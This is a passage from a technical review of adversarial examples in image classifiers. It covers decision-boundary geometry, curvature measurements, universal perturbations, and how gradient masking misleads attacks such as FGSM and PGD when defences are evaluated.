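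Another objection to the linear explanation of adversarial examples is that some linear classifiers have none. In one constructed dataset, the left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on this data learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Moving an image to the SVM's decision boundary turns the right half grey, which people would also place between the two classes.

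They also point out that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet on ImageNet are invisible and look like noise. The linear MNIST results may therefore not explain how deep networks behave.

These objections show that neither linearity nor a large number of pixels is enough to produce adversarial examples. They are consistent with the distance formula for linear classifiers, which correctly gives an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.5 for the half-black, half-white images. Tilting is another reason training might produce a classifier whose boundary is close to the data.

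### Regularisation and leftover weights

An SVM tilts its boundary when this helps it fit unusual training examples. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, limits this tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their half-black and half-white images with pure noise. With regularisation, the SVM's boundary was about 3° from that of the nearest centroid classifier. Without it, the SVM fitted every training image, including the noise, and the angle was 87°. The perturbations that fooled the unregularised SVM were barely visible and looked like noise, as they do for GoogLeNet. On MNIST 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the angle from 4° to 83°, and test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation.

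They suggested that deep networks overfit in a similar way, but acknowledged that they did not know how to regularise them effectively. Even for an SVM, the penalty prevented strong tilting only when it applied to raw pixel values. After they rescaled each pixel by its own variation, the most accurate SVM had a test error of 1.2% but deviated by about 86°.

The SVMs never tilted along directions in which the training data did not vary, because tilting that way would not have helped them fit the data, so the 85° example needs a different explanation. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) provides one, which is that random initial weights remain in these directions after training. One small perturbation built from these weights can change the network's classification of many different inputs. Starting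 with smaller weights or penalizing their size reduces the effect.

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object that the leftover weights lose their influence if training continues long enough, because the other weights keep growing. In their model, each cluster of data has a random offset in the extra dimensions, and the network learns to use these offsets. In their simulations, networks that started with smaller weights were almost as vulnerable, which suggests that leftover weights are not the only cause.

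Adversarial training can straighten a tilted decision boundary. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, trained small ReLU networks to separate two elongated clouds of points. Natural training produced a boundary tilted along the direction of low variance. Adversarial training straightened it, and allowing larger perturbations straightened it more. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports a related result for a two-dimensional dataset with a central region where the data do not determine the best answer. There, the boundary was shorter and simpler after adversarial training than after natural training.

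### Directions that lead off the data

In the tilting example, one direction leads away from the data. The number of such directions, called the codimension, is the dimension of the input space minus that of the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) that high codimension is a major cause of adversarial examples.

In one experiment, two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3 were placed in spaces of increasing dimension. The ideal boundary is always 1 away from both circles, and 1,000 training points on each circle cover it densely. Naturally trained networks still became steadily less robust to FGSM and the basic iterative method, both with ℓ2 budgets, as the codimension rose. Since the circles never changed, the extra dimensions must have caused the decline.

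Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also found that 93% of FGSM perturbations at codimension 500 were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle. This is weaker evidence, because the direct path from one circle to the other is also perpendicular, so attacks on the ideal boundary would fall within 10° too.

High codimension also makes it harder to learn a robust boundary from examples. To withstand every change up to ε, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model adversarial training as a method that guarantees correct answers only inside balls around the training points. For example, the data could lie on two parallel squares that are 2 apart in d dimensions, with just enough training points for balls of radius 1 to cover the squares. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's volume formula, the balls would fill at most about π/d of the tube of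 radius 1, which is less than 1% for d = 500.

They prove that for flat k-dimensional data of this kind, such a method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as a nearest neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of the closest training point. For k = 20 the factor is about a thousand. The proof assumes the worst case for the network's answers outside the balls, so a real network could do better. In their experiment with two such squares, a network trained on PGD examples with ε = 1 still made errors at smaller budgets, and it made more of them at higher codimension. Increasing the number of training points from 450 to 6,498 helped, but a nearest neighbour classifier with 450 was still more robust.

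### A conflict between norms

The best boundary also depends on the norm. For the spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, the best ℓ2 boundary is 0.15 from the inner sphere everywhere. A construction by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell shows that the best ℓ∞ boundary is much closer to the inner sphere in some places.

Take the inner point (1, 0, …, 0), and place a box of half-width Δ against the outside of the sphere there. The centre of the box is (1 + Δ, 0, …, 0), and its farthest corners touch the outer sphere when

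(n + 3)Δ² + 4Δ + 1 = 1.3²

When the dimension n is 500, Δ is 0.033. The centre of the box is equally far from both spheres in ℓ∞, so the best ℓ∞ boundary passes through it. The centre differs from the inner point in only one coordinate, so its ℓ2 distance from that point is also 0.033, less than a quarter of 0.15. This distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Therefore, no single boundary is optimal in both norms. The construction concerns the worst points, which lie on the coordinate axes, where random data almost never fall. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell nevertheless think this conflict is why the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained for ℓ∞ robustness, was only 35% accurate under a published ℓ2 attack.

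### Directions that help to classify

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) argue that networks create boundaries only along directions that help to separate the classes, and are nearly insensitive to all others. This seems to contradict the tilting account.

Their artificial data had 100 dimensions. One direction separated the classes perfectly and the other 99 contained only random noise. They trained a network with ten hidden layers and used DeepFool to estimate how far a point must move, within a chosen set of directions, before the answer changes:

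| Allowed directions | Median ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|
| The separating direction | 2.5 |
| The 99 noise directions together | 12.4 |
| Three random directions, unrestricted | 27.9 |
| Three random directions within the noise | 102 |

If the boundary were flat, distances of 2.5 and 12.4 would correspond to a tilt of about 11°, which would shorten the overall boundary distance by only 2%. Such a small tilt agrees with the tilting account, because a large one would make the network rely on the noise in the other 99 directions and misclassify training examples.

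In a second dataset, the network could separate the classes along either of two directions. Along one, a small gap separated the classes. Along the other, the classes alternated at intervals of 10, so a boundary that crossed this direction repeatedly could stay about 5 from every point. The network used the alternating pattern when the gap parameter was below 0.2. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to a straight cut through the gap, even at a parameter of 1, where the boundary was at most 1 from the points. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training favours boundaries that let straight paths connect points of the same class. The boundary may therefore end up close to the data even along a direction that is useful for classification.

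They then tested the idea on real images by altering their low frequencies, which correspond to broad shapes, and their high frequencies, which correspond to fine detail. On MNIST and ImageNet, the distance to the boundary was short for low-frequency changes and long for high-frequency ones. When they swapped the low and high frequencies and trained new networks of the same design, the pattern largely reversed, so the data must have caused it.

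### How the accounts fit together

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists boundary geometry, inputs off the data and local linearity as separate explanations. On artificial data, they mostly describe different situations. The spheres have 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, too many for even a million points to cover, so errors remain on the spheres themselves. The circles have only one dimension, which 1,000 points cover easily, and the adversarial examples lie off the circles, where there is no data. The theorem for spheres limits how far the data can be from the nearest error at a given error rate, but a tilted boundary can make the actual distance much smaller than accuracy would suggest.

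The accounts disagree about directions in which the data do not vary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 images and trained a network on what was left. The network's boundary was far away along the high frequencies, although it had never seen any variation there. By contrast, Haldar and colleagues added a uniform grey border to MNIST digits and found that networks trained on digits with wider borders were easier to fool. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions, and those trained on larger images were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ PGD, although the estimated dimension of the data barely changed. The first experiment measured distance to the boundary along the directions without variation, while the other two measured overall robustness, but together they show that networks are not always vulnerable along such directions.

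For photographs, it is unclear which directions are empty. Haldar and colleagues estimate the dimension of CIFAR-10 at 9 to 32 out of 3,072, depending on the method. Melamed and colleagues find that 98 directions account for 90% of the variation and 216 for 95%, so much of the remaining space contains a little variation rather than none. That resembles Tanay and Griffin's low-variance case more than Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's circles. Artificial data can show that each mechanism can bring the boundary close to the data. How much each contributes in an image classifier depends on the shape of the real data, which none of these experiments reproduces.

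## Measurements of the boundary in trained networks

The decision boundary of a trained image classifier has no simple formula, so researchers study it one point at a time. They search for points where the classifier's prediction changes and measure their distance from the original image. Some also calculate how sharply the boundary bends at those points.

### Finding the nearest boundary point

FGSM and PGD often end well past the boundary, but measuring the distance to it requires the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) calls this a minimal perturbation, and calls the perturbations from FGSM and PGD ε-constrained.

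DeepFool approximates the minimal perturbation by applying the first-order distance estimate repeatedly. With two classes, each step computes

x_{t+1} = x_t − F(x_t) · ∇F(x_t) / ‖∇F(x_t)‖₂²

This is Newton's method for finding a zero, extended to many dimensions. The steps tend to end on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the total change by 2% to cross it.

In the curved example used above to explain PGD, F(u, v) = 0.6 − u − 0.1v + 0.8v², the first DeepFool step goes from (0, 0) to about (0.594, 0.059), where F is still 0.003. The second step reaches the boundary at about (0.597, 0.059), an ℓ2 distance of 0.600 from the start. The nearest boundary point is at about (0.598, 0.031), which is 0.598 away. The shortest path to a boundary meets it at a right angle, and DeepFool's path is about 5° off. The error in distance is small here but can be larger where the boundary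 curves more.

Other minimum-norm attacks, such as the L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues, minimise a weighted sum of two terms, one for the size of the perturbation and one that favours a wrong answer. They repeat the search with different weights to find the smallest perturbation that works, which takes much longer than DeepFool. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool needed 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS more than 50, but their average perturbations were almost the same size, at 2.3% and 2.4% of the image's ℓ2 norm.

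FGSM perturbations averaged 12% on the same network. This figure exaggerates FGSM's weakness because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, and measured the perturbations in ℓ2, which the sign step is not designed for. They also noticed that on some datasets FGSM could not fool the network on every image, however large they made ε.

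Binary search measures the distance to the decision boundary along a chosen direction. It starts with a point that has the original prediction and a point farther along that has a different one. It then tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which the prediction changes, and repeats. This requires no gradients, but it may find a later crossing instead of the first. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the distance along the direction of the first-order estimate is often close to the smallest distance that a full search finds.

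The distances from all these methods are upper bounds, because the boundary may be closer in a direction that the search missed.

### Principal curvatures

A surface can bend differently in different directions. A cylinder, for example, is straight along its length but curves around its circumference. The curvature in a given direction is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits a path in that direction, so a flat surface has a curvature of zero.

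At a boundary point of a CIFAR-10 network, 3,071 independent directions run along the boundary. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) describes the boundary near such a point as a paraboloid. Its axes are the principal directions, and the 3,071 curvatures along them are the principal curvatures.

Paiton and colleagues call the curvature positive where the boundary bends around the image, like the inside of a shell, and negative where it bends away from the image. For a direction t of length 1 along the boundary, the curvature is

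κ(t) = −tᵀHt / ‖∇F‖₂

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F. In the example, the boundary runs almost exactly in the v direction near its closest point. The second derivative there is 1.6 and the gradient has a length of about 1, so the curvature is about −1.6. A sideways move of length s therefore leaves the boundary about 0.8s² farther ahead than a flat one would be.

ReLU networks complicate the curvature calculation because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and all the bending occurs where their linear regions meet. Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks with ELUs, a smooth version of ReLUs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had earlier instead estimated second derivatives from the gradients at two nearby points.

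Published curvature formulas do not all agree. Paiton and colleagues tested two older ones on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. The formula of Poole and colleagues had an average error of 1/(nr) in n dimensions. This error comes exactly from an extra zero for the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and the formula is correct once that zero is discarded. A formula printed in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was off by as much as 150,000 where the correct value was 0.1, because it omits a step that rescales the gradient to length 1. The omission may be only in the printed formula, and Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier measurements may have been correct.

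### Close boundaries in many directions

Paiton and colleagues searched for 50 directions per image, whereas most earlier studies examined one or two. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70. For each design, they compared a naturally trained network with one adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

Their search first looks for the shortest change that causes a misclassification and keeps all pixel values valid. It then looks for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on. For the two ResNet-50 networks, the accuracy along the first and tenth directions was:

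| ℓ2 size of change | Natural, 1st direction | Natural, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

Each figure equals the network's accuracy on unaltered images multiplied by the share of the 100 images that it still classifies correctly. For the naturally trained network, the boundary was therefore within 0.25 of 98 images along the first direction and 89 along the tenth. After adversarial training, the counts were 12 and 0. A change of 0.25 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by only about 1/255.

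Ignoring limits on pixel values, the search could find at most nine directions in a ten-class network with linear logits. Such a network has at most nine flat boundaries around an image, one for each rival class. Each step of the search would use up at least one independent perpendicular to these boundaries, and a tenth direction at right angles to all the perpendiculars would never reach a boundary. The search found 50 directions for every image, so at least some boundaries must bend around the image or return in several places.

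Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of these directions and used binary search to find the boundary along each. The average distance to the boundary grew smoothly and at a decreasing rate as they included more directions. The averages cover only the combinations that reached the boundary before any pixel left its valid range. In some subspaces, as few as 40% of them did so for the naturally trained network and 60% for the adversarially trained one, so the boundary isn't close in every combination.

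These results contradict the suggestion of Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples occupy isolated pockets. If they did, then after a small turn away from the adversarial direction, the distance to the boundary would jump or there would be no boundary to find. The measurements are still compatible with robustness to noise. On average, a random direction in 3,072 dimensions has only 1.6% of its squared length within a given 50-dimensional subspace, so little of the noise lies along the directions in which the boundary is close.

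In *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) found paths between images of the same class that stayed within that class's region. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* examined straight lines between correctly classified photographs of ships. Of these lines, 89% stayed entirely within the region classified as "ship", and paths made of one or more such lines connected every pair of photographs. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) examines whether a loop within a class region can be filled in without leaving that region.

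The choice of network mattered much less than the training method. The two naturally trained networks had similar boundary distances. Among the adversarially trained networks, the boundary was somewhat farther away in WideResNet-70. On MNIST, the trends were similar across five random initialisations. The search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the MNIST images, probably because pixels that are already black or white leave little room for valid changes.

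### Where the boundary bends

In the 2017 preprint *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi and colleagues found that the boundary near natural images is flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few. Different images share these few directions, and the network is sensitive to changes along them and nearly insensitive to changes along the rest. They also found more negative curvature than positive. A class region with a negatively curved boundary is not convex, because the neighbouring region bulges into it.

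A two-dimensional picture of the boundary depends heavily on the plane chosen. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show four cross-sections near the same image. The boundary is strongly curved in two of them and flat in a third. In the fourth, which uses two random directions, the boundary is very far from the image.

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at the boundary points along ten directions for each of 50 images. Every point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. In the naturally trained network, the average over all principal directions tended to be negative, and curvature was much stronger within the subspaces of close directions than within random ones. Curvature was also stronger at boundary points next to adversarial examples than at points between two test images.

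Adversarial training flattened the boundary in all these places. The change was smallest within random subspaces, where the naturally trained boundary was already fairly flat. Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurement on WideResNet-70, using only ten images and eight directions each to limit computation, and found a similar pattern. The samples are small, and strictly speaking the results apply only to networks with smooth units, although using ELUs had little effect on accuracy or robustness.

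### One perturbation for many images

The shared curved directions make universal perturbations possible. A universal perturbation is a single vector that changes the predicted class of most images when added to them. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) compared two explanations for these perturbations, one based on flat boundaries and the other on curved boundaries.

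In the flat model, every image is at distance 1 from a flat boundary, and the perpendiculars from the images to the boundary all lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Some vector of length at most √(em)/δ then provably changes the answer for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images, when either added or subtracted. A linear classifier with ten classes has m = 9, so for 80% of the images the bound is about 25 times the boundary distance. For m = 50 it is 58 times, which is no smaller than random noise would need in 3,072 dimensions. Deep networks have an m larger than the number of classes, so flat boundaries can't fully explain why such small universal perturbations work on them.

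When a boundary has positive curvature, so that it bends around an image, a step at right angles to the shortest path can reach it. The same step would never reach a flat boundary. If the image is at a distance r from the boundary and the radius of curvature is R, the step has length √(2Rr − r²), which is 3r when R = 5r. If the boundaries of most images bend this way along the same directions, one vector can cross them all, even though the images have different nearest boundary points. In the curved model, the bound is roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, where κ measures the curvature and m is now the number of shared curved dimensions.

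They tested the idea on LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged the curvature matrices at the boundary points of 100 training images and kept the directions with the largest positive average. On 1,000 new images, the boundary was also positively curved along most of these directions. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions changed the network's answer on nearly 85% of validation images, though they were only a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool it on most images. An earlier algorithm for universal perturbations had a similar success rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from the subspace spanned by perpendiculars to the boundary fooled the network less often, which supports the curved model.

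The positive curvature in these directions is compatible with the negative averages that Paiton and colleagues found, because a boundary can bend away from an image in most directions and still bend around it in the few that an attacker needs.

### Noise and crossing angles

The many slightly negative curvatures matter more for noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 per value moves a CIFAR-10 image in all 3,071 dimensions parallel to the boundary. If the average curvature is −0.02, the boundary recedes by about 0.03, which is as far as the noise typically moves the image towards or away from it. That curvature corresponds to a radius of 50, so the same boundary would be nearly flat over the distance covered by an attack that moves the image by 0.25.

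*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) defines the persistence of an image as the largest amount of Gaussian noise at which at least 70% of noisy copies keep its predicted class. On the ImageNet network VGG-16, PGD examples made from photographs of goldfinches had an average persistence about a twelfth of that of the original images. On AlexNet, an older network, it was about a third.

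Persistence dropped abruptly at the boundary along a straight line from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial example. If the boundary were flat, persistence would approach zero in the same way from both sides. Bell and colleagues conclude that the boundary bends in favour of the original class, so that noise tends to leave the photograph's class unchanged but changes the adversarial example's class. In the simplest MNIST networks, persistence was instead higher for adversarial examples than for natural digits. Fooling those networks required much larger changes, which moved the digits far into the other class.

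They also measured the angle at which straight lines cross the boundary. They located each crossing by binary search, found many other boundary points nearby, and calculated the perpendicular to the surface through those points. Lines between two test images crossed obliquely. Lines from a test image to an adversarial example were closer to perpendicular but still oblique, as expected from an attack that finds a fairly short path but not the shortest.

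When a line crosses the boundary obliquely, the nearest point on the boundary is closer than the crossing point. If the line meets a flat boundary at 10° to the surface, the perpendicular distance is 17% of the distance along the line. Bell and colleagues suggest that this obliqueness is related to adversarial vulnerability, which fits Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting account. But lines between images in a high-dimensional space would rarely be perpendicular to any boundary, so the angle by itself is weak evidence that training tilted the boundary.

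### Changes during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to track the boundary distance during training. Their main example was a convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. After each epoch, they measured the distance for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

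Before training, the boundary was very close to the images. The average distance jumped during the first pass through the training data, then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later, even as accuracy improved. The average was nearly the same for training and test images.

Overfitting probably didn't cause the distance to shrink, because test error was still falling at the time. The network also had the capacity for a more distant boundary. When Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with PGD examples, the same design kept a much larger average distance, which declined only slightly. On MNIST, the average rose a little and ended at nearly twice the value for natural training. The ℓ2 distance grew even though the attack used in training had an ℓ∞ budget.

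With both kinds of training, misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and they got closer as training continued. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that reducing the loss moves the boundary towards misclassified images. Once the boundary passes such an image, the image is classified correctly but is still very close to the boundary, which lowers the average distance for correctly classified images. They add that this can't account for the whole decline.

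The size of the boundary is a separate property from its distance. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate it from the volume of a thin layer around the boundary. When the layer is thin enough, its volume is proportional to the boundary's surface area. To estimate this volume, they sample random points, apply FGSM with a very small ε to each, and count how often the network's prediction changes. The small step makes FGSM accurate enough and limits the computation needed.

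The networks differed in their rate of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units. Among convolutional networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, those with a smaller boundary were more accurate. The relationship was less stable for fully connected networks. The method can underestimate the size of the boundary, because FGSM misses the boundary where the gradient has vanished. This happened increasingly when training continued long past the lowest test loss. A small boundary also doesn't imply robustness, because it can still pass close to every image.

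### One step or many

FGSM works well when the boundary is nearly flat and the gradient at the image points towards it. For example, a CIFAR-10 image might lie at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 from the boundary. With a budget of ε = 8/255, the FGSM step has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. If the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary and its entries are roughly normally distributed, the step moves the image about 1.39 towards the boundary and 1.05 sideways. The step would fall short only if the boundary receded by 1.29 over that sideways distance, which requires a curvature of about −2.3, or a radius of 0.43. The boundary is far flatter than that in most directions.

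Attacks, however, do not move in typical directions. Paiton and colleagues found the strongest curvature in the subspaces where the boundary is closest. An FGSM step misses the boundary if the boundary recedes sharply along the sideways part of the step, whereas PGD can undo the sideways part, as in the curved example.

Where the boundary curves around the image, PGD can reach it in many directions. The 50 perpendicular directions reported by Paiton and colleagues may explain why Mądry and colleagues found PGD perturbations almost at right angles to each other, although the first study measured distances in ℓ2 and the second ran PGD with ℓ∞.

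A flatter boundary should also reduce the advantage of multi-step attacks over single-step ones. Using many steps instead of one lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points for the naturally trained Inception v3 of Kurakin and colleagues, but by only 10 for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The comparison is only suggestive because the data, perturbation budgets and targets differ, but it agrees with the flattening that Paiton and colleagues measured. Some training methods penalise curvature directly for the same reason.

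## Attacks that fail although the boundary is near

A failed FGSM or PGD attack is weak evidence that the decision boundary is far away, because the search may have missed an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to break a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

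Gradient masking means that gradients no longer lead to the decision boundary even though it is still near. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, warns that masking can stop gradient-based attacks without reducing the space of adversarial perturbations. Masking has several causes, and the attacker needs a different remedy for each.

### Saturated loss

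With two classes and a logit margin of m, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = −∇F / (1 + e^m)

Except at small margins, the factor in front of ∇F in the loss gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−m), where m is the margin. It is 0.000045 at m = 10 and about 2 × 10⁻²² at m = 50. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so the shrinking doesn't affect the attack as long as the computer can still represent the numbers. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and e^(−m) falls below it at a margin of about 103. The factor then rounds to zero, every entry of the gradient is zero, and FGSM returns the image unchanged.

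The three-pixel linear classifier used above to explain FGSM had F = 0.7 and an ℓ∞ boundary distance of 0.2, so FGSM with ε = 0.25 succeeded. The attack still works if both logits are multiplied by 100, which raises the margin to 70. Multiplying them by 200 instead raises the margin to 140, and FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, although the boundary is still 0.2 away. PGD started at the image leaves it unchanged too. Both attacks work again in 64-bit arithmetic, where the factor that scales the loss gradient reaches zero only at a margin of about 745.

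Rounding can distort the gradient well before it vanishes. One part of the gradient lowers the correct class's score, with weight 1 − p_i, and another raises the rivals' scores, with weights p_j. At a margin of about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds p_i to exactly 1, so the first part disappears and only the part that raises the rivals' scores remains. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies such errors for targeted and untargeted attacks, before and after they succeed, and derives a scaling of the logits that minimises the errors. An earlier loss, MIFPE, divides all the logits by the gap between the top two, which it treats as a constant, before computing the cross-entropy, so that the gap is always 1.

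Some published defences had vanishing gradients. Croce and Hein ran 100 iterations of PGD on a defended CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and the attack had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack effective.

### Steps without a usable slope

Some defences process the image with an operation that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Increasing the value to 0.69 doesn't change the code, so the slope is zero, but increasing it to 0.71 changes the code to 1111111000. The network's answer can change at such a jump, but the gradient doesn't show this.

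Athalye and colleagues attack these defences with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards to obtain the network's output but uses a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. For thermometer encoding, the approximation replaces each jump with a ramp. Many other defences clean up the image before classifying it, and the cleaned image is close to the original. For these, BPDA computes the gradient as if the cleaning step changed nothing, using the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image. The forward pass has to use the real defence, because using the approximation in both directions made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

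The units in a spiking neural network either fire or stay silent, so designers train the network with an invented "surrogate" slope. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) notes that attackers commonly reuse the surrogate from training, which can make the attack ineffective and the network look safe. It therefore tries several surrogates on each image until one succeeds.

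A very long computation can also make gradients vanish or explode. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace an image with a more probable one nearby, and the PixelDefend paper describes an attack through the whole process as impractical for this reason. BPDA avoids the problem by skipping the long computation in the backward pass.

### Randomness

A network that randomly shifts, resizes or switches off parts of its input has a slightly different boundary each time it runs, so a gradient from one run may point towards a boundary that has moved by the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many runs. If the random choices are independent between runs, averaging k gradients reduces the noise by a factor of √k.

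Stochastic activation pruning randomly drops units in each layer. Its developers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step and corrected a numerical instability, which reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. Another defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs. Its developers had dismissed an attack over a larger range of random choices as "computationally impossible", but expectation over transformation (EOT) made the network misclassify every image ten times out of ten.

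### A rough loss surface

Even a smooth, deterministic network can mislead an attacker if its loss surface has small ripples. Suppose that changing one pixel value by t changes the score difference to

F(t) = 0.5 − 10t + 0.02 sin(1000t)

with the angle in radians. The ripple never changes F by more than 0.02, so the boundary is at about t = 0.05 with or without it. But it changes the slope by up to 20. At t = 0 the slope is +10 instead of −10, so the gradient points away from the boundary.

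With a budget of 0.06, FGSM moves to t = −0.06, where F is about 1.1, and fails. PGD with steps of 0.001 moves to −0.001, then to −0.002, and then alternates between these two points indefinitely. PGD with steps of 0.12, twice the budget, also first moves to −0.06. The slope there has the right sign, so the second step crosses the whole range to 0.06, where F is −0.11, and the attack succeeds.

Croce and Hein found the same pattern in real defences. Steps of 2ε usually worked much worse than shorter ones, but they worked best on a few networks with masked gradients. Croce and Hein describe PGD with steps this long as an informed random search.

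### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They covered those that claimed robustness against white-box attacks without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Data | Reported robust accuracy | Under the adapted attack |
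|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The attacks on image transformations had an ℓ2 budget, and the others had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Defense-GAN, which resembles PixelDefend, was the only defence the attacks broke partially, and they fooled it on 45% of MNIST digits. Two defences did not mask their gradients, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it, and the attacks could not reduce the accuracy of either below the reported figure.

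Masking can also make training less effective. The network in the second row was trained on examples from an attack that the encoding had weakened, and it ended up less robust than an ordinary network trained on PGD examples. Networks trained only on FGSM examples can learn to mask their gradients without any special component.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing for lack of good gradients:

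- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative search has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
- Examples transferred from another network succeed more often than white-box ones. Adversarial examples evidently exist within the budget, and the white-box attack missed them.
- Success stays below 100% with an unlimited budget. At ε = 0.5, an ℓ∞ attacker can already turn every image into the same uniform grey, which has the correct answer for only one class.
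- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none, for instance among 100,000 points in the box.
- A larger budget does not increase success, although every change allowed before is still allowed.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its developers' own tests. The adversarially trained version was 80% accurate under their white-box attack but only 67% accurate on adversarial examples made for a different network.

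A network can show some of these signs without masking its gradients. PGD can do worse than FGSM on a network with good gradients if its steps are too short to cross the box, and FGSM alone can become weaker with a larger budget, as it did on Inception v3. A network can also mask its gradients without showing any of the signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that add random noise, although it does not cover every case.

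Comparisons with gradient-free attacks have the same limitation. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates slopes from the network's outputs at randomly chosen nearby points. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type of model except one, and the paper concludes that only that one masks its gradients. Although a stronger SPSA attack would have been good evidence of masking, a weaker one is less informative, because both attacks may have missed the boundary and SPSA used only 16 or 32 samples for each estimate.

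A test by Zimmermann and colleagues checks whether an attack can find a boundary that is known to be near. It replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every input has an adversarial example nearby. If the attack fails on the modified network, it has missed an example that exists.

### AutoAttack

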